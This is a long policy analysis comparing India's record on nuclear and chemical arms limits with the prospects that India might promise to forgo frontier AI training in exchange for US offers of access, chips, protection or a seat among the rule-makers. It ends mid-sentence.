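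Haksar probably didn't write the note. Yogesh Joshi's *Waiting for the Bomb* (2017) found that it has no signature, date or secrecy marking, and that a related paper in the same collection refers to "the final chapter of this book". It looks like somebody's draft manuscript that ended up among Haksar's papers. The foreign ministry's leaders turned down a similar proposal from one of their own officials, and the atomic energy department argued against a strategic nuclear force in 1970. Fear of China explains well why India kept the option of a bomb, but not why it waited ten years after China's test to test a nuclear device.

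Indian officials stressed the treaty's inequality. Haksar's briefing calls it one-sided because it bound the countries without nuclear weapons and required no disarmament from those that had them. Jha complained to McNamara that inspectors would visit India's civilian plants but not America's. The objection was sincere, but it is hard to separate from India's fear of China, its neighbor and the most troubling of the five countries the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons. An equally one-sided treaty that excluded China from the five would have been easier to sell in Delhi.

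Domestic politics made signing harder. Indira Gandhi had devalued the rupee in 1966 under Western pressure, and her own party had reacted fiercely. The right-wing opposition was campaigning for a bomb and attacking her for taking part in the NPT talks at all. A second concession to foreigners would have been dangerous for her. Politics also affected the 1974 test, which took place during a national railway strike and briefly distracted the public from it. Haksar had wanted to delay the test until an election. But domestic politics is only part of the explanation, because a prime minister who could have shown voters real protection from China would have had a better case for signing.

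The scientists had interests of their own. Bhabha told his colleague Raja Ramanna, "We must have the capability," and said that talk of Gandhi and non-violence could come afterwards. Bowles called Sarabhai one of the main architects of India's position on the treaty. But the scientists disagreed about weapons. Bhabha thought $20 million would buy a reasonable capability. In 1966 his colleague Homi Sethna warned that a small arsenal was worse than none, because it would tempt China to strike first. He thought a credible arsenal would need 150 bombs. At 20 bombs a year and $100 million in annual running costs, that would have taken seven and a half years and cost $750 million, excluding missiles. Sethna still opposed the NPT. The scientists' influence is clearer in 1974, when they wanted to go ahead with the nuclear test and the economists around Indira Gandhi wanted to stop them.

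China seems the most important of the four explanations for the refusal. The other three made it easy for the government to refuse and politically damaging to sign.

### Could a better guarantee have won a signature?

Jayita Sarkar's *The Making of a ‘Ship-to-Mouth’ Nuclear Power* (2014) argues that Johnson's administration cared about non-proliferation but wouldn't take the steps needed to keep India from choosing the bomb. South Asia had become a lower priority, and officials assumed India would go nuclear eventually. Sarkar considers this wait-and-see policy self-defeating and reads India's 1968 refusal to sign the treaty as a tacit decision for the bomb.

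Kennedy, in *India's Nuclear Odyssey*, also thinks that outside support mattered. In the 1960s and 1970s India had implicit backing against China from both superpowers, which made a bomb less urgent. India built its arsenal when Soviet support weakened in the late 1980s and Rajiv Gandhi's disarmament diplomacy failed. On this account, protection worked for about two decades, though most of it was unwritten.

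Others doubt that any wording would have been enough. Noorani recalls that even in 1949, when the United States was joining NATO, its secretary of state told Congress that the American response to an attack on an ally would not be automatic. Jha wrote that however firm the legal duty, "some excuse can always be found to delay action". Haksar told Indira Gandhi in July 1967 that signing would leave India's security problem unchanged, and Yogesh Joshi's account of the period largely confirms that her advisers believed this.

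These historians disagree less than they seem to, because Kennedy is explaining when India built weapons, while Haksar was advising on whether to sign away the right to build them. Foreign backing appears to have delayed the bomb, but there is little sign that it could have persuaded India to give up that right. The two possible exceptions are a formal American alliance, which India turned down before anyone drafted it, and a joint guarantee of automatic action, which neither superpower would give. Sarkar's evidence shows that Washington didn't try very hard, so nobody can be certain. But when India got a firmer commitment, from Moscow in 1971, it tested a nuclear device within three years. According to Yogesh Joshi, one historian who has worked in Hungarian archives sees the test as a declaration of independence from the Soviet Union.

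### How far AI resembles the bomb

An AI limit that let the current leaders continue would repeat the treaty's 1967 cut-off almost exactly. Suppose it exempted any country whose companies had already trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States would qualify and China probably would, as both did under the treaty, but India would not, because its best model so far, Sarvam 105B, used less than a hundredth of that compute. The unwritten assurance of access that India obtained in June 2026 is even weaker than Johnson's 1964 statement, which was at least public.

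A guarantee of access to AI has one advantage over a nuclear guarantee, which is that India can test it every day. India could have tested an American promise to retaliate against China only in the middle of a catastrophe. A few years of uninterrupted service would give Indian officials some reason to trust a promise to supply models, but the suspension of Anthropic's models means that record has to start again from July 2026.

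India is less likely to promise to limit its training of AI models because they have civilian value. A country can give up nuclear bombs and keep its nuclear power stations, and the NPT's drafters relied on that. India still objected to losing peaceful nuclear explosions, which never became useful. A frontier model that can find flaws in an enemy's network can also write software for a bank, so India would give up far more by accepting a limit on training than it would have by signing the NPT. Access to foreign models would make up for some of the loss, for as long as India had that access.

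India left its nuclear knowledge largely unused for more than a decade after 1974 and could still build weapons when it wanted them. AI progresses so quickly, however, that a team that stopped training large models for that long would have very little useful knowledge left.

Imported chips push in the other direction, at least in their effect on what India does. Canada supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium for the 1974 test, and once India had the reactor, it could run it for decades, whatever Canada thought. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so American suppliers could refuse to sell India each new generation. India may well stay below the frontier for this reason alone, without promising to do so. Indian officials saw the United States hold back fuel for the Tarapur reactors, and they might be unwilling to make such a promise to a supplier that already had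 so much power over them.

Private ownership of AI probably makes restraint a little easier. India's nuclear scientists worked for a single government department, under a chairman who answered to the prime minister and helped write the country's position on the treaty. Nobody in Indian AI has that standing. The companies' interests also differ. Sarvam trains models and rents out foreign ones, while Tata Consultancy Services builds on Claude and would gain much from guaranteed access. But the government would have to police private data centres to keep its commitments, and an American president would have to bind companies as well as officials.

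AI also differs from nuclear weapons in a way Jha could not have imagined, because Indians can download China's models, while China's bomb only gave India a reason to worry. As long as they can, a Chinese lead in AI is less frightening than a Chinese lead in warheads, and India has less need to build its own frontier model in response.

Together, the differences make India more likely to hold back in practice and less likely to promise to. It did much the same with nuclear weapons between 1968 and the late 1980s.

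Indian writers mostly use the comparison to argue for building more. Goswami reads technology denial hopefully, and Kapoor and Zutshi more cautiously, but all three treat the nuclear programme as proof that India can get past foreign restrictions. Raja Mohan (2026), in *The Bhabha Blueprint*, a column for the February AI summit, agrees that only countries with real capability get to shape the rules. But he writes that after Bhabha's death India misread the politics of nuclear technology and was isolated by the mid-1970s. Its civilian programme stagnated while China and South Korea, which had started later, built industries that now export reactors. He wants India to build AI at home while deepening its partnerships with the United States and other advanced economies.

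South Korea is the more telling of his two examples because it joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state and learned to build reactors with foreign help. It also had an alliance with the United States and hosted American troops, which India would not have accepted.

India still rejects the treaty but has since found advantages in it. In *Memo from New York* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, Sanaa Alvira argues that the NPT puts some limited pressure on China's nuclear expansion and that India's reputation rests partly on following the treaty's norms voluntarily. She worries about the treaty's decline after its members failed in May 2026 to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. Alvira isn't writing about AI, but an Indian official who accepted her argument might hope that other countries would sign similar limits on AI, which India could respect without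 signing.

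## When has India accepted limits on its own technology?

On 26 August 1996 India's foreign minister, I. K. Gujral, told Parliament that India would not sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. Eight days later India completed its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required it to destroy all its chemical weapons under international inspection. An earlier government had decided in October 1995 to ratify, according to the Indian news site Rediff, and the new one went through with it. So India must have had reasons for refusing the nuclear treaties other than a general dislike of limits. India has accepted several more limits since then, though none on a technology its leaders thought they still needed.

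### The chemical stockpile

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must declare and destroy any they have. No member is exempt for having built them early, as the five nuclear powers are under the NPT. India's Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals writes in *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that the treaty puts all its members "on an equal footing".

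In 1997 India declared 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, according to NTI's *India Chemical Overview*. It had earlier told the United Nations and Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons. Patel (2015), in *The state practice of India and the development of international law*, infers that India may have made them after August 1992, when it signed an agreement with Pakistan in which both countries denied having any. ThePrint's *I.K. Gujral* (2017) suggests that India already had them when it signed. In it, a newspaper editor recalls asking Gujral, by then prime minister, whether India had lied in that agreement. Gujral smiled and remarked on how well the country had kept its secrets. India had either lied in the agreement or broken it later, so other governments would have good reason to want inspectors to check any promise it made about AI.

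India first had to report where it kept the mustard agent and which plants had made it, and submit a plan for destroying both. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked these declarations on site. They then stayed at the destruction plants while they ran, tested samples, and visited the stores to check that nobody was removing stock. India needed one extension and was the third country to finish. It did so on 16 March 2009, six weeks before its new deadline, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2009* (2010).

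Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical companies. In 2009 India was one of six countries that together received more than half of the OPCW's 208 industry inspections. By 2017 it had the second-most declared facilities in the world, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2017). This is the best evidence that India would let foreigners inspect private businesses, at least when its rivals have to do the same.

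The treaty was easy to defend in Delhi because it imposed equal duties, so China also had to declare its facilities and admit inspectors. Pakistan had signed but not ratified it when India made its declaration, and ratified four months later. Rediff reported that India could also leave with 90 days' notice. In August 1997 Gujral told Parliament that India still knew how to make the weapons and that "this by itself is a deterrent", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *CWC Developments* (1997). He added that destruction would be gradual and that India could reconsider.

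The mustard agent was of little use to the army. *India and its Obligations*, published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, puts the share loaded into artillery shells at less than 2 per cent, or about 20 tonnes. Gujral told the editors that India no longer needed chemical weapons. Fairness and inspection made the treaty acceptable, but India also gave up little by joining, and one case can't show how much each mattered. India also kept its chemical industry, and with it the ability to rearm. A limit on training AI models would be harder to accept because it would stop Indians from acquiring the ability in the first place.

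Some Indians thought their country had been too quick to destroy its chemical weapons. Chellaney (2009), in *Chemical Weapons*, complained that India had hurried while the United States expected to miss the treaty's final deadline of 2012 by at least nine years. The United States finished in 2023. The disparity was unfair, but India had given up nothing it wanted to keep.

### The testing moratorium

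The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Gujral rejected in 1996, also sets the same rule for every country, banning nuclear explosions of any size. His reasons are in *Statement re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a record from the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. The treaty had no timetable for disarmament and did not stop countries from refining their weapons without explosions. The five recognised nuclear powers had carried out about 2,000 tests between them and could learn much more from computers and laboratory experiments. India had tested once, so an equal rule would have left it far behind.

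Gujral also objected that the treaty could not take effect until India and 43 other named countries ratified it, which he saw as imposing an obligation on India. But negotiators added that clause only after India had said it would not sign, so it can't have caused the refusal. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, prime minister during the 1998 tests, explained the motive more frankly. In a statement to Parliament that May, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *South Asia Nuclear Crisis* (1998), he called keeping the nuclear option open "the primary reason" for rejecting the treaty. An Indian diplomat had earlier told reporters at the United Nations (1996) that India would still negotiate a test ban if it came with a deadline for eliminating nuclear weapons. India risked little by offering this, since no nuclear power was likely to accept such a deadline.

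In the same statement Vajpayee confirmed that India would voluntarily stop testing, and said it was willing to move towards making this a legal commitment. "Restraint, however, has to arise from strength," he told Parliament. The tests had also made restraint easier. India's weapons scientists said the results had greatly improved their ability to simulate new designs on computers. K. Santhanam, who had helped to run the tests, claimed in 2009 that the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its intended power. The government denied this, but Indians who believe Santhanam have a reason to want another test.

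The moratorium on nuclear testing was one of several proposals India took into talks with Washington. According to the Rajya Sabha (1998), Parliament's upper house, the others included stricter export controls and negotiations on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, though its need for South Asian support after the 11 September attacks probably mattered more than the moratorium. Nobody inspects India's test site, but foreign seismometers would very likely detect a test big enough to be useful.

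After 28 years, India's moratorium on nuclear testing is still voluntary. IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal agreement* (2026) reports that Manish Tewari, an MP speaking for India at the UN in October 2026, reaffirmed the moratorium as a unilateral policy. He also offered to make India's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first legally binding. A binding test ban would limit which weapons India can develop, and India seems much more willing to accept binding limits on when it can use them.

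### The civil nuclear agreement

India came closest to trading restraint for benefits in its nuclear deal with the United States. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek "full civil nuclear energy cooperation" with India, which was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. In return, India would open its civilian nuclear plants to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. The deal let India keep its nuclear weapons and did not cap their number.

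Under the separation plan of March 2006, India classed 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors as civilian. Outlook India's *India's Separation Plan* shows that inspectors were already visiting four of the 14, and that two more were under construction with Russian help at Kudankulam in southern India. The real concession was the other eight, which were Indian-built. India also agreed to shut CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

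Eight power reactors stayed closed to inspectors, as did the experimental fast breeders, which can produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The government told the Parliament of India (2006) that it alone would decide whether a future reactor was civilian and that it would face no constraint on building military ones. Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* observes that the plan largely matched India's negotiating position. American critics argued that the plan might help the weapons programme, because imported uranium for civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs.

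The separation is also imperfect. The Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* identifies a third group of plants that are civilian but closed to inspectors, and finds that the links between the groups are hard to see from outside.

After losing its American fuel supply for Tarapur, India wanted more than an ordinary contract. The United States promised to help India build a fuel reserve that could last its reactors' lifetimes. If supplies stopped anyway, the two governments would together ask countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. President Bush told Congress in September 2008 that these commitments were political, not legally binding. The reserve was the most valuable part because India can use fuel it has already stored whatever Congress does, just as it can keep running AI models it has already downloaded.

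Even this mild bargain nearly brought down the government. Communist parties, whose votes kept Manmohan Singh's coalition in office, feared that the deal would tie India's foreign policy to Washington's and withdrew their support in July 2008. Singh survived the confidence vote that month by 275 to 256. The main opposition party, the BJP, voted against him and had complained that the deal would restrict India's freedom to test nuclear weapons. During the proceedings, opposition members waved bundles of cash that they said were bribes. Given how close Singh came to losing office over a deal that left India's arsenal alone, one that capped it would almost certainly have failed.

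In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, exempted India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear plants to inspection. The day before, India had repeated its pledge to maintain a moratorium on nuclear testing. The pledge remained voluntary, but India would now lose much more by breaking it, since American law would normally end nuclear cooperation after a test. India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in May 2009.

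India soon got uranium for its reactors, which had been running far below capacity for lack of fuel. It could now buy from countries such as Kazakhstan and Canada. The reactors it had expected from Western companies didn't come, as the Takshashila Institution's *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (2026) recounts. Russia was the only foreign country that went on to build more reactors in India.

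The usual explanation is a liability law that Parliament passed in 2010. Many Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people at and around a plant run by an American company's Indian subsidiary. In most countries, only the operator of a nuclear power station pays for an accident, up to a fixed limit, but the Indian law let operators recover money from their suppliers. According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, foreign companies considered the risk commercially unviable, and an insurance pool announced in 2015 didn't reassure them.

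*SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* (Oak and Budhwar, 2026) reports that the government introduced a bill to replace the law in December 2025. Under the resulting SHANTI Act, suppliers are liable only if their contracts make them so. CSIS doubts that a nuclear boom will follow, because reactor power costs about ₹6 a kilowatt-hour, compared with roughly ₹3.1 to ₹3.5 for recent solar projects with storage. India has about 8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, around a thirtieth of its renewable capacity.

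Given those prices, liability can't be the whole explanation. But the promised reactors did not arrive for 17 years partly because of a law that Parliament passed after the deal, so the United States had not settled the terms by reaching agreement with an Indian prime minister. The uranium and acceptance as a legitimate nuclear customer turned out to be worth more to India than the reactors.

### Joining the export-control groups

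India used to resent the groups of countries that coordinate export controls. Patel notes that it strongly opposed the Australia Group, which covers chemicals and biological agents, because developing countries expected such groups to disappear once the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. After the nuclear deal, India tried to join these groups. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods in December 2017, and the Australia Group in January 2018.

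Members agree to license sensitive exports and to tell one another about sales they have refused. They send no inspectors, so the system depends on each country enforcing its own rules. India's record is imperfect. Patel mentions a company that lost its export licence in 1992 after shipping a nerve-agent ingredient to Syria, and another that the government prosecuted a decade later over exports to Iraq. But Indian controls on some chemicals were already stricter than the convention required.

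Membership restricted what Indians could sell without limiting what they could build, and it allowed India to build a longer-range missile. India makes the BrahMos cruise missile with Russia. Russia had kept the missile's range just under 300 kilometres because of the missile group's export guidelines. After India joined the group, the partners extended the range to more than 400 kilometres.

India also gained standing. In *India in Australia Group* (2018), Arvind Kumar, an Indian professor of geopolitics, treats admission to the group as recognition of an impeccable non-proliferation record. Membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement gave India some power, because members decide by consensus and, as Goswami points out, any of them can block changes to the control lists.

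China has used the same kind of rule against India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India applied in 2016, with American support, and China objected that new members should first have signed the NPT. Pakistan applied at about the same time, which gave Beijing another reason to ask for general criteria instead of an exception for India. India can buy nuclear goods under the 2008 exemption, which the United States helped it get, but it is still not a member and has no vote on the group's rules. The United States has not been able to secure membership for it.

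### What India tends to accept

| Limit | What India gave up | What it gained | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Its stockpile and production plants | The same duties for China and, soon afterwards, Pakistan | OPCW inspectors |
| Testing moratorium | Further nuclear tests, for as long as it chooses | Better relations with Washington | Nobody formally |
| Civil nuclear agreement | Military use of its civilian reactors | Uranium, and an exemption from suppliers' rules | IAEA inspectors at civilian sites |
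| Export-control groups | Some freedom to export | Membership and easier trade | Mostly India itself |

India tends to accept a limit if it applies to everyone, or if it leaves India's most important capabilities alone and raises its status. Indian officials emphasise equality, but India's past decisions have depended more on protecting its capabilities. Under the nuclear deal, India accepted permanent inspections that the five recognised nuclear powers don't face, because the inspections didn't cover its weapons. Patel argues that India's conduct on disarmament reflects power and interest, which fits most of these cases.

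India has rejected some limits even when they applied equally to every member. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has the same rules for all its members, yet Tewari told the UN that it creates no obligations for India. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so India would be disarming alone. India also refused to sign the test ban, although it had far more support, including signatures from all five recognised nuclear powers. India evidently accepts a universal limit only if it binds its rivals in practice, and may refuse even then if they are already ahead.

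India does not always accept what other members later add to a treaty it has joined. In June 2018, most countries voting at a special OPCW meeting decided that the organisation's staff should identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. India voted against the decision because, according to a statement published by its embassy in the Netherlands, the new mechanism went beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention. An agreement on AI training is likely to need tighter limits over time, and India would probably want a veto over them.

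In all four cases in the table, India already had the technology it agreed to limit. It had made the mustard, tested its bombs and built its missiles before it made any promises about them, which fits Vajpayee's remark about strength. Two older treaties are exceptions. In 1963 India joined a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where it carried out its first test in 1974. Two months after that test, it ratified the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, though it apparently had no biological weapons programme to give up.

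## Could any offer from one partner lead India to forgo frontier AI?

India has so far accepted limits mostly on things it already had and could spare, but a promise to forgo frontier AI would cover something it hasn't built yet and may want later. Only the United States could plausibly get such a promise, since no Indian government could make one to China. Washington could offer protection, access, chips, money, a share in research or a role in making the rules, and it could threaten to withhold chips if India refused.

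### Proposals to trade benefits for restraint

In the best-known design, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its allies would lead a group whose members regulate frontier AI to common safety standards, share its benefits and keep advanced chips away from outsiders. Poorer members could choose among cash, cheap access to frontier models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity and training for local staff. A member that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models.

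O'Keefe sets no limit on members' compute. An Indian company could train the world's largest model if it met the safety standards, so India could join without forgoing frontier AI. But he also wants the benefits to be "robust to their defection", meaning that a country could not collect them and then break its word. That counts against handing over chips and model weights (a model's trained parameters), the things India would most want on its own soil.

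*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to a real exchange. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import advanced chips only if an international body had certified its AI regulation. The United States and its allies could then train frontier models together. India is not a US ally, so it might have to obey the chip rules without joining the training project. The Indian government would also view anything described as an NPT for AI unfavourably, whatever its terms.

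*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. It favours several "responsible states" having powerful AI, and India would presumably be one of them. But sellers would track every chip, and the chips themselves might check their location and need regular authorisation from abroad to keep running. Someone abroad could then shut down India's data centres, even though India had made no promise about training.

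### Protection

The United States promises to defend Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. India sought a similar guarantee, known as extended deterrence, in 1967. Today India has about 180 warheads, by outside estimates, and can threaten Chinese cities without another country's permission. An American nuclear guarantee would add little, and India would have to enter something very like an alliance to get it.

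India is more likely to face another clash in Ladakh or another short war with Pakistan. American help in those conflicts would be worth more to India, but it would draw the United States into border disputes between nuclear powers.

Nuclear weapons don't deter AI-enabled crime, so protection against it is a more interesting offer. In November 2026 CERT-In and the national cybercrime centre warned financial firms about hackers who use AI agents to break into payment systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026). The thieves send the money to accounts at several banks and quickly withdraw it or transfer it again. Power grids and water systems may be even more exposed. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that attackers of such systems have a lasting advantage because operators can take years to install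 security fixes.

A defender therefore gains much from having the best model before attackers do. Washington could promise CERT-In each new American model a few weeks before its general release. India would not have to join an alliance, and its officials could see each time whether Washington had kept its promise. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of research at the think tank GovAI, Clare, Manning and Dennis also conclude that sharing defensive AI probably carries fewer risks than some other kinds of sharing.

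India would still be wary. When CERT-In gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, officials said testing would be slow because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", Free Press Journal reports. A model that finds security flaws in India's payment systems may reveal them to anyone who can read its logs. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June 2026 suspension also locked out partner countries' cyber defenders.

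The United States would also have trouble demanding much in return for this help, because it has reasons to give it for free. Indian and American banks use much of the same software, so the United States benefits when Indians find flaws in it. No published report mentions any Indian promise in return for Mythos.

### Making access credible

India's existing assurance is a spoken one, which Krishnan reported in June. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department still had the power to withdraw access.

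The easiest improvement would be to require notice. Congress could forbid the department to withdraw a model from Indian users without six months' warning, the time the delivery company DoorDash thought it might need to replace a deeply embedded model. Washington would insist on an exception for emergencies, and it treated Fable 5 as an emergency. A compromise might let American officials review a new model for as long as they liked, but end the emergency exception once Indians had used the model for three months. That would roughly turn the June assurance into law. A later Congress could still repeal the law, much as an earlier one overrode the promise of fuel for Tarapur.

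A copy of the model in India would be harder to take back. An American company could store encrypted weights in an Indian data centre, with a third party, perhaps a bank in Singapore, holding the key and releasing it if access stopped. The hardware is manageable. Suppose the model had two trillion parameters stored at one byte each (companies seldom publish the real figures). At 80 gigabytes to an H100 chip, the weights would fill

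2 × 10¹² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 25 chips,

and 32 would leave some working room. A thousand copies would need 32,000 chips, most of the IndiaAI Mission's pool. That might carry the government and critical services through a cut-off, though probably not the whole economy.

The main problem is who controls the release of the key. If an American official can stop it, the copy is useless in the situation it is meant for. If no American can stop it, India could provoke a dispute and keep a frontier model, which is the defection O'Keefe wants to prevent. Spies might steal the copy too. American officials have worried about this before. The diffusion rule of January 2025 also regulated where companies could store advanced model weights, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

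Storing an older model would lower the risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical deal in which China gets the previous generation of American models, but only after threatening war. India can't make a comparable threat. An older American model would also compete with Chinese models that Indians can download for free. Its main advantage would be that the Indian armed forces might agree to use it.

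The two governments could also build up a stock of chips in India, copying the fuel reserve in the civil nuclear agreement. Chips age much faster than uranium, so the United States would have to top up the reserve regularly, and it could stop. The chips would have to run without foreign authorisation, which rules out the remote licensing in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Penalties would have to fall on the American government, because commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier whose government forbids delivery. The US government might therefore place a deposit in a third country and forfeit it to India if access were cut off. India's promise to forgo frontier AI should also lapse on the day access stops. Washington would give up nothing by accepting that clause, but by the time it freed India to train large models, India's engineers would have gone years without doing so.

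Other schemes would give India some power to retaliate. Sharma imagines India withholding robots and manufacturing from countries that cut it off, but India doesn't yet have the robots. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), about chips with built-in devices that enforce agreed rules, discusses shared access to leading models and vetoes over computing power. An Indian veto over American data centres would make a promise of access credible, but no American government would grant one.

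The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in buying reliable access. It has reportedly put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, over a hundred times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Joshi describes its financial commitments, including investments in American firms, as a form of geopolitical insurance. The UAE also brought its security standards closer to America's. It still has its own open-weight models, such as Falcon and Jais. The United States made demands about whom the UAE worked with, but there is no sign that it asked the UAE to stop training models.

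### Chips and money

Chips are an odd thing to offer in exchange for a promise not to train, because the chips that run a model can usually train one too. The seller could build in restrictions to prevent this. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes chips that connect only to approved partners, or that need separate permission to train. India would then own hardware controlled from abroad, even though it can already buy ordinary chips.

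Cash comes with fewer conditions. Clare and colleagues mention a global fund, and a kind of bond that would buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends. India's population makes any such scheme expensive. Paying every Indian ten dollars a year would cost more than $14 billion. The US Congress is unlikely to vote for that, and ten dollars would make little difference to each recipient. A payment of $1 billion a year would be easier to arrange but would equal only about 0.2 per cent of the Indian government's annual spending.

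National pride would also make such an offer hard to accept. India turned down money from foreign governments after the 2004 tsunami and after floods in the state of Kerala in 2018, although it accepted oxygen equipment and medicines during the pandemic in 2021. An annual American payment for not building something would give the opposition an easy way to attack the government. By contrast, companies at the February AI summit pledged about $260 billion for Indian data centres, by Sharma's count, and ministers did not have to justify any concession in return.

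### A joint laboratory

Several proposals would move frontier training into an international laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) presents one as a way for countries otherwise left out of the AI race to influence the technology and share its benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire advanced systems and distribute them to people underserved by the market. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such ideas, lists joint laboratories among the incentives for signing a treaty, alongside shared resources and limits on trade with states that don't meet the standards.

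The appeal for India is that a few hundred Indians could learn there how to run very large training jobs. India has done something similar in nuclear fusion. It joined the ITER reactor project in France in 2005, supplies about 9 per cent of the construction, mostly as components, and has a right to the resulting technology. China, Russia and the United States are also members, and no member had to give up fusion research at home.

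A laboratory run by Washington would offer weaker terms. Even *MAGIC* expects staff to be screened for security and conflicts of interest, which could exclude Indians who had worked with Russian institutes. If the site were in California, American officials could also lock out the Indian staff, as they did Anthropic's foreign employees in June. India might therefore ask for a second site at home with its own copy of the weights, but that would raise the same objection about defection.

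India would probably join a well-designed laboratory, but it would be much less likely to make that laboratory the only place where Indians could train a large model, particularly if American companies kept training their own models separately.

### A seat among the rule-makers

India's governments care a good deal about status, and have campaigned for decades for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Washington could offer India a seat on whatever body sets the compute limit, decides when to raise it and investigates breaches. That would give India more than the title of potential "comprehensive partner".

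But seats tend to go to countries that could cause trouble. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes the United States and China the first members of its executive council and lets other states join if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. India would gain leverage by building a frontier model and lose some by promising not to. It would therefore do best to secure the seat, with a veto over any tightening of the limit, before making the promise, though the founders would prefer that the promise come first.

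Washington also can't get India a seat by itself on a body it shares with Beijing, as it found when it backed India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It could set up a body with India alone, but Indians would notice that only India had promised to forgo frontier AI.

### What chip denial would do

Washington could also pressure India by bringing back a national cap on chips, or by requiring India to promise to forgo frontier AI before buying each new generation. This would work in practice because India has no other good source of advanced chips.

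The political effect would probably be the opposite, as it was after the June order. *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) reports that officials were investing in Indian models that month while asking Washington for reliable access. They saw the two as complementary. A minister who agreed to give up frontier AI under an open threat would have a hard time in Parliament, where a much milder nuclear deal nearly brought down a government.

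The threat to refuse chips is also somewhat self-defeating. If Washington can hold India back that way, it doesn't need to offer anything in return for a promise to forgo frontier AI. It would want a promise mainly because some chips get past export controls, better methods let developers do more with fewer chips, and a lasting embargo would wreck the partnership. American chip companies would also lose a large market under an embargo.

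American pressure might work better if it stayed quiet and vague, as it partly did over Russian oil. India could then slow a training project and blame the budget. Washington would get some restraint for a while, but it couldn't hold a later Indian government to it.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what an offer of access would have to achieve. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and cover the full duration of a promise.

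Say that access to the best American models is worth 40 to India, and that d is the chance of a cut-off. A cut-off would take away the 40 and do further damage, costing 90 if India had kept its own frontier programme and 150 if it hadn't. The programme costs 10 and has a 15 per cent chance of yielding 100, so it is worth

0.15 × 100 − 10 = 5.

If India keeps both its access and its programme, it can expect

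40 × (1 − d) − 90d + 5 = 45 − 130d.

At a 20 per cent chance of a cut-off, that is 19. If India promises to forgo frontier AI, it can expect

40 × (1 − d) − 150d = 40 − 190d,

which at the same 20 per cent is only 2. The promise beats 19 when d is below 21 ÷ 190, or about 11 per cent. So the American offer has to cut the risk nearly in half, and Indian officials have to believe that it will.

The table shows how the 11 per cent changes when one of the other inputs is halved or doubled and the rest stay the same.

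| Input and starting value | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut-off without a deal, 20% | 4% | 25% |
| Value of access, 40 | 10% | 13% |
| Programme's chance of success, 15% | 15% | 3% |
| Programme's cost, 10 | 8% | 16% |

The value of a deal depends most on how likely a cut-off would be without one. Access itself hardly matters, because India has it with or without a deal until a cut-off happens. An official who puts the existing risk at 10 per cent would need the deal to lower it to 4 per cent. One who puts it at 40 per cent would accept 25 per cent, but would have little reason to trust a supplier they considered so likely to cut India off.

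The second factor is the programme's chance of success. If that rises above 36 per cent, even a perfect guarantee of access isn't enough to lead India to forgo frontier AI. This is a reason for Washington to make any offer early, while the Indian programme still looks unlikely to succeed.

A threat would also change the calculation. If American officials raised the risk of a cut-off from 20 to 40 per cent for a country that refused, keeping the programme would be worth −7, and a promise with an 11 per cent risk would look very good by comparison. But the same officials would be giving the guarantee, so Indian officials might well raise their estimate of both risks.

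### What India already gets without promising

The calculation assumes that only the promise brings the risk down. If Washington gives India the same reliability anyway, keeping the programme is better by
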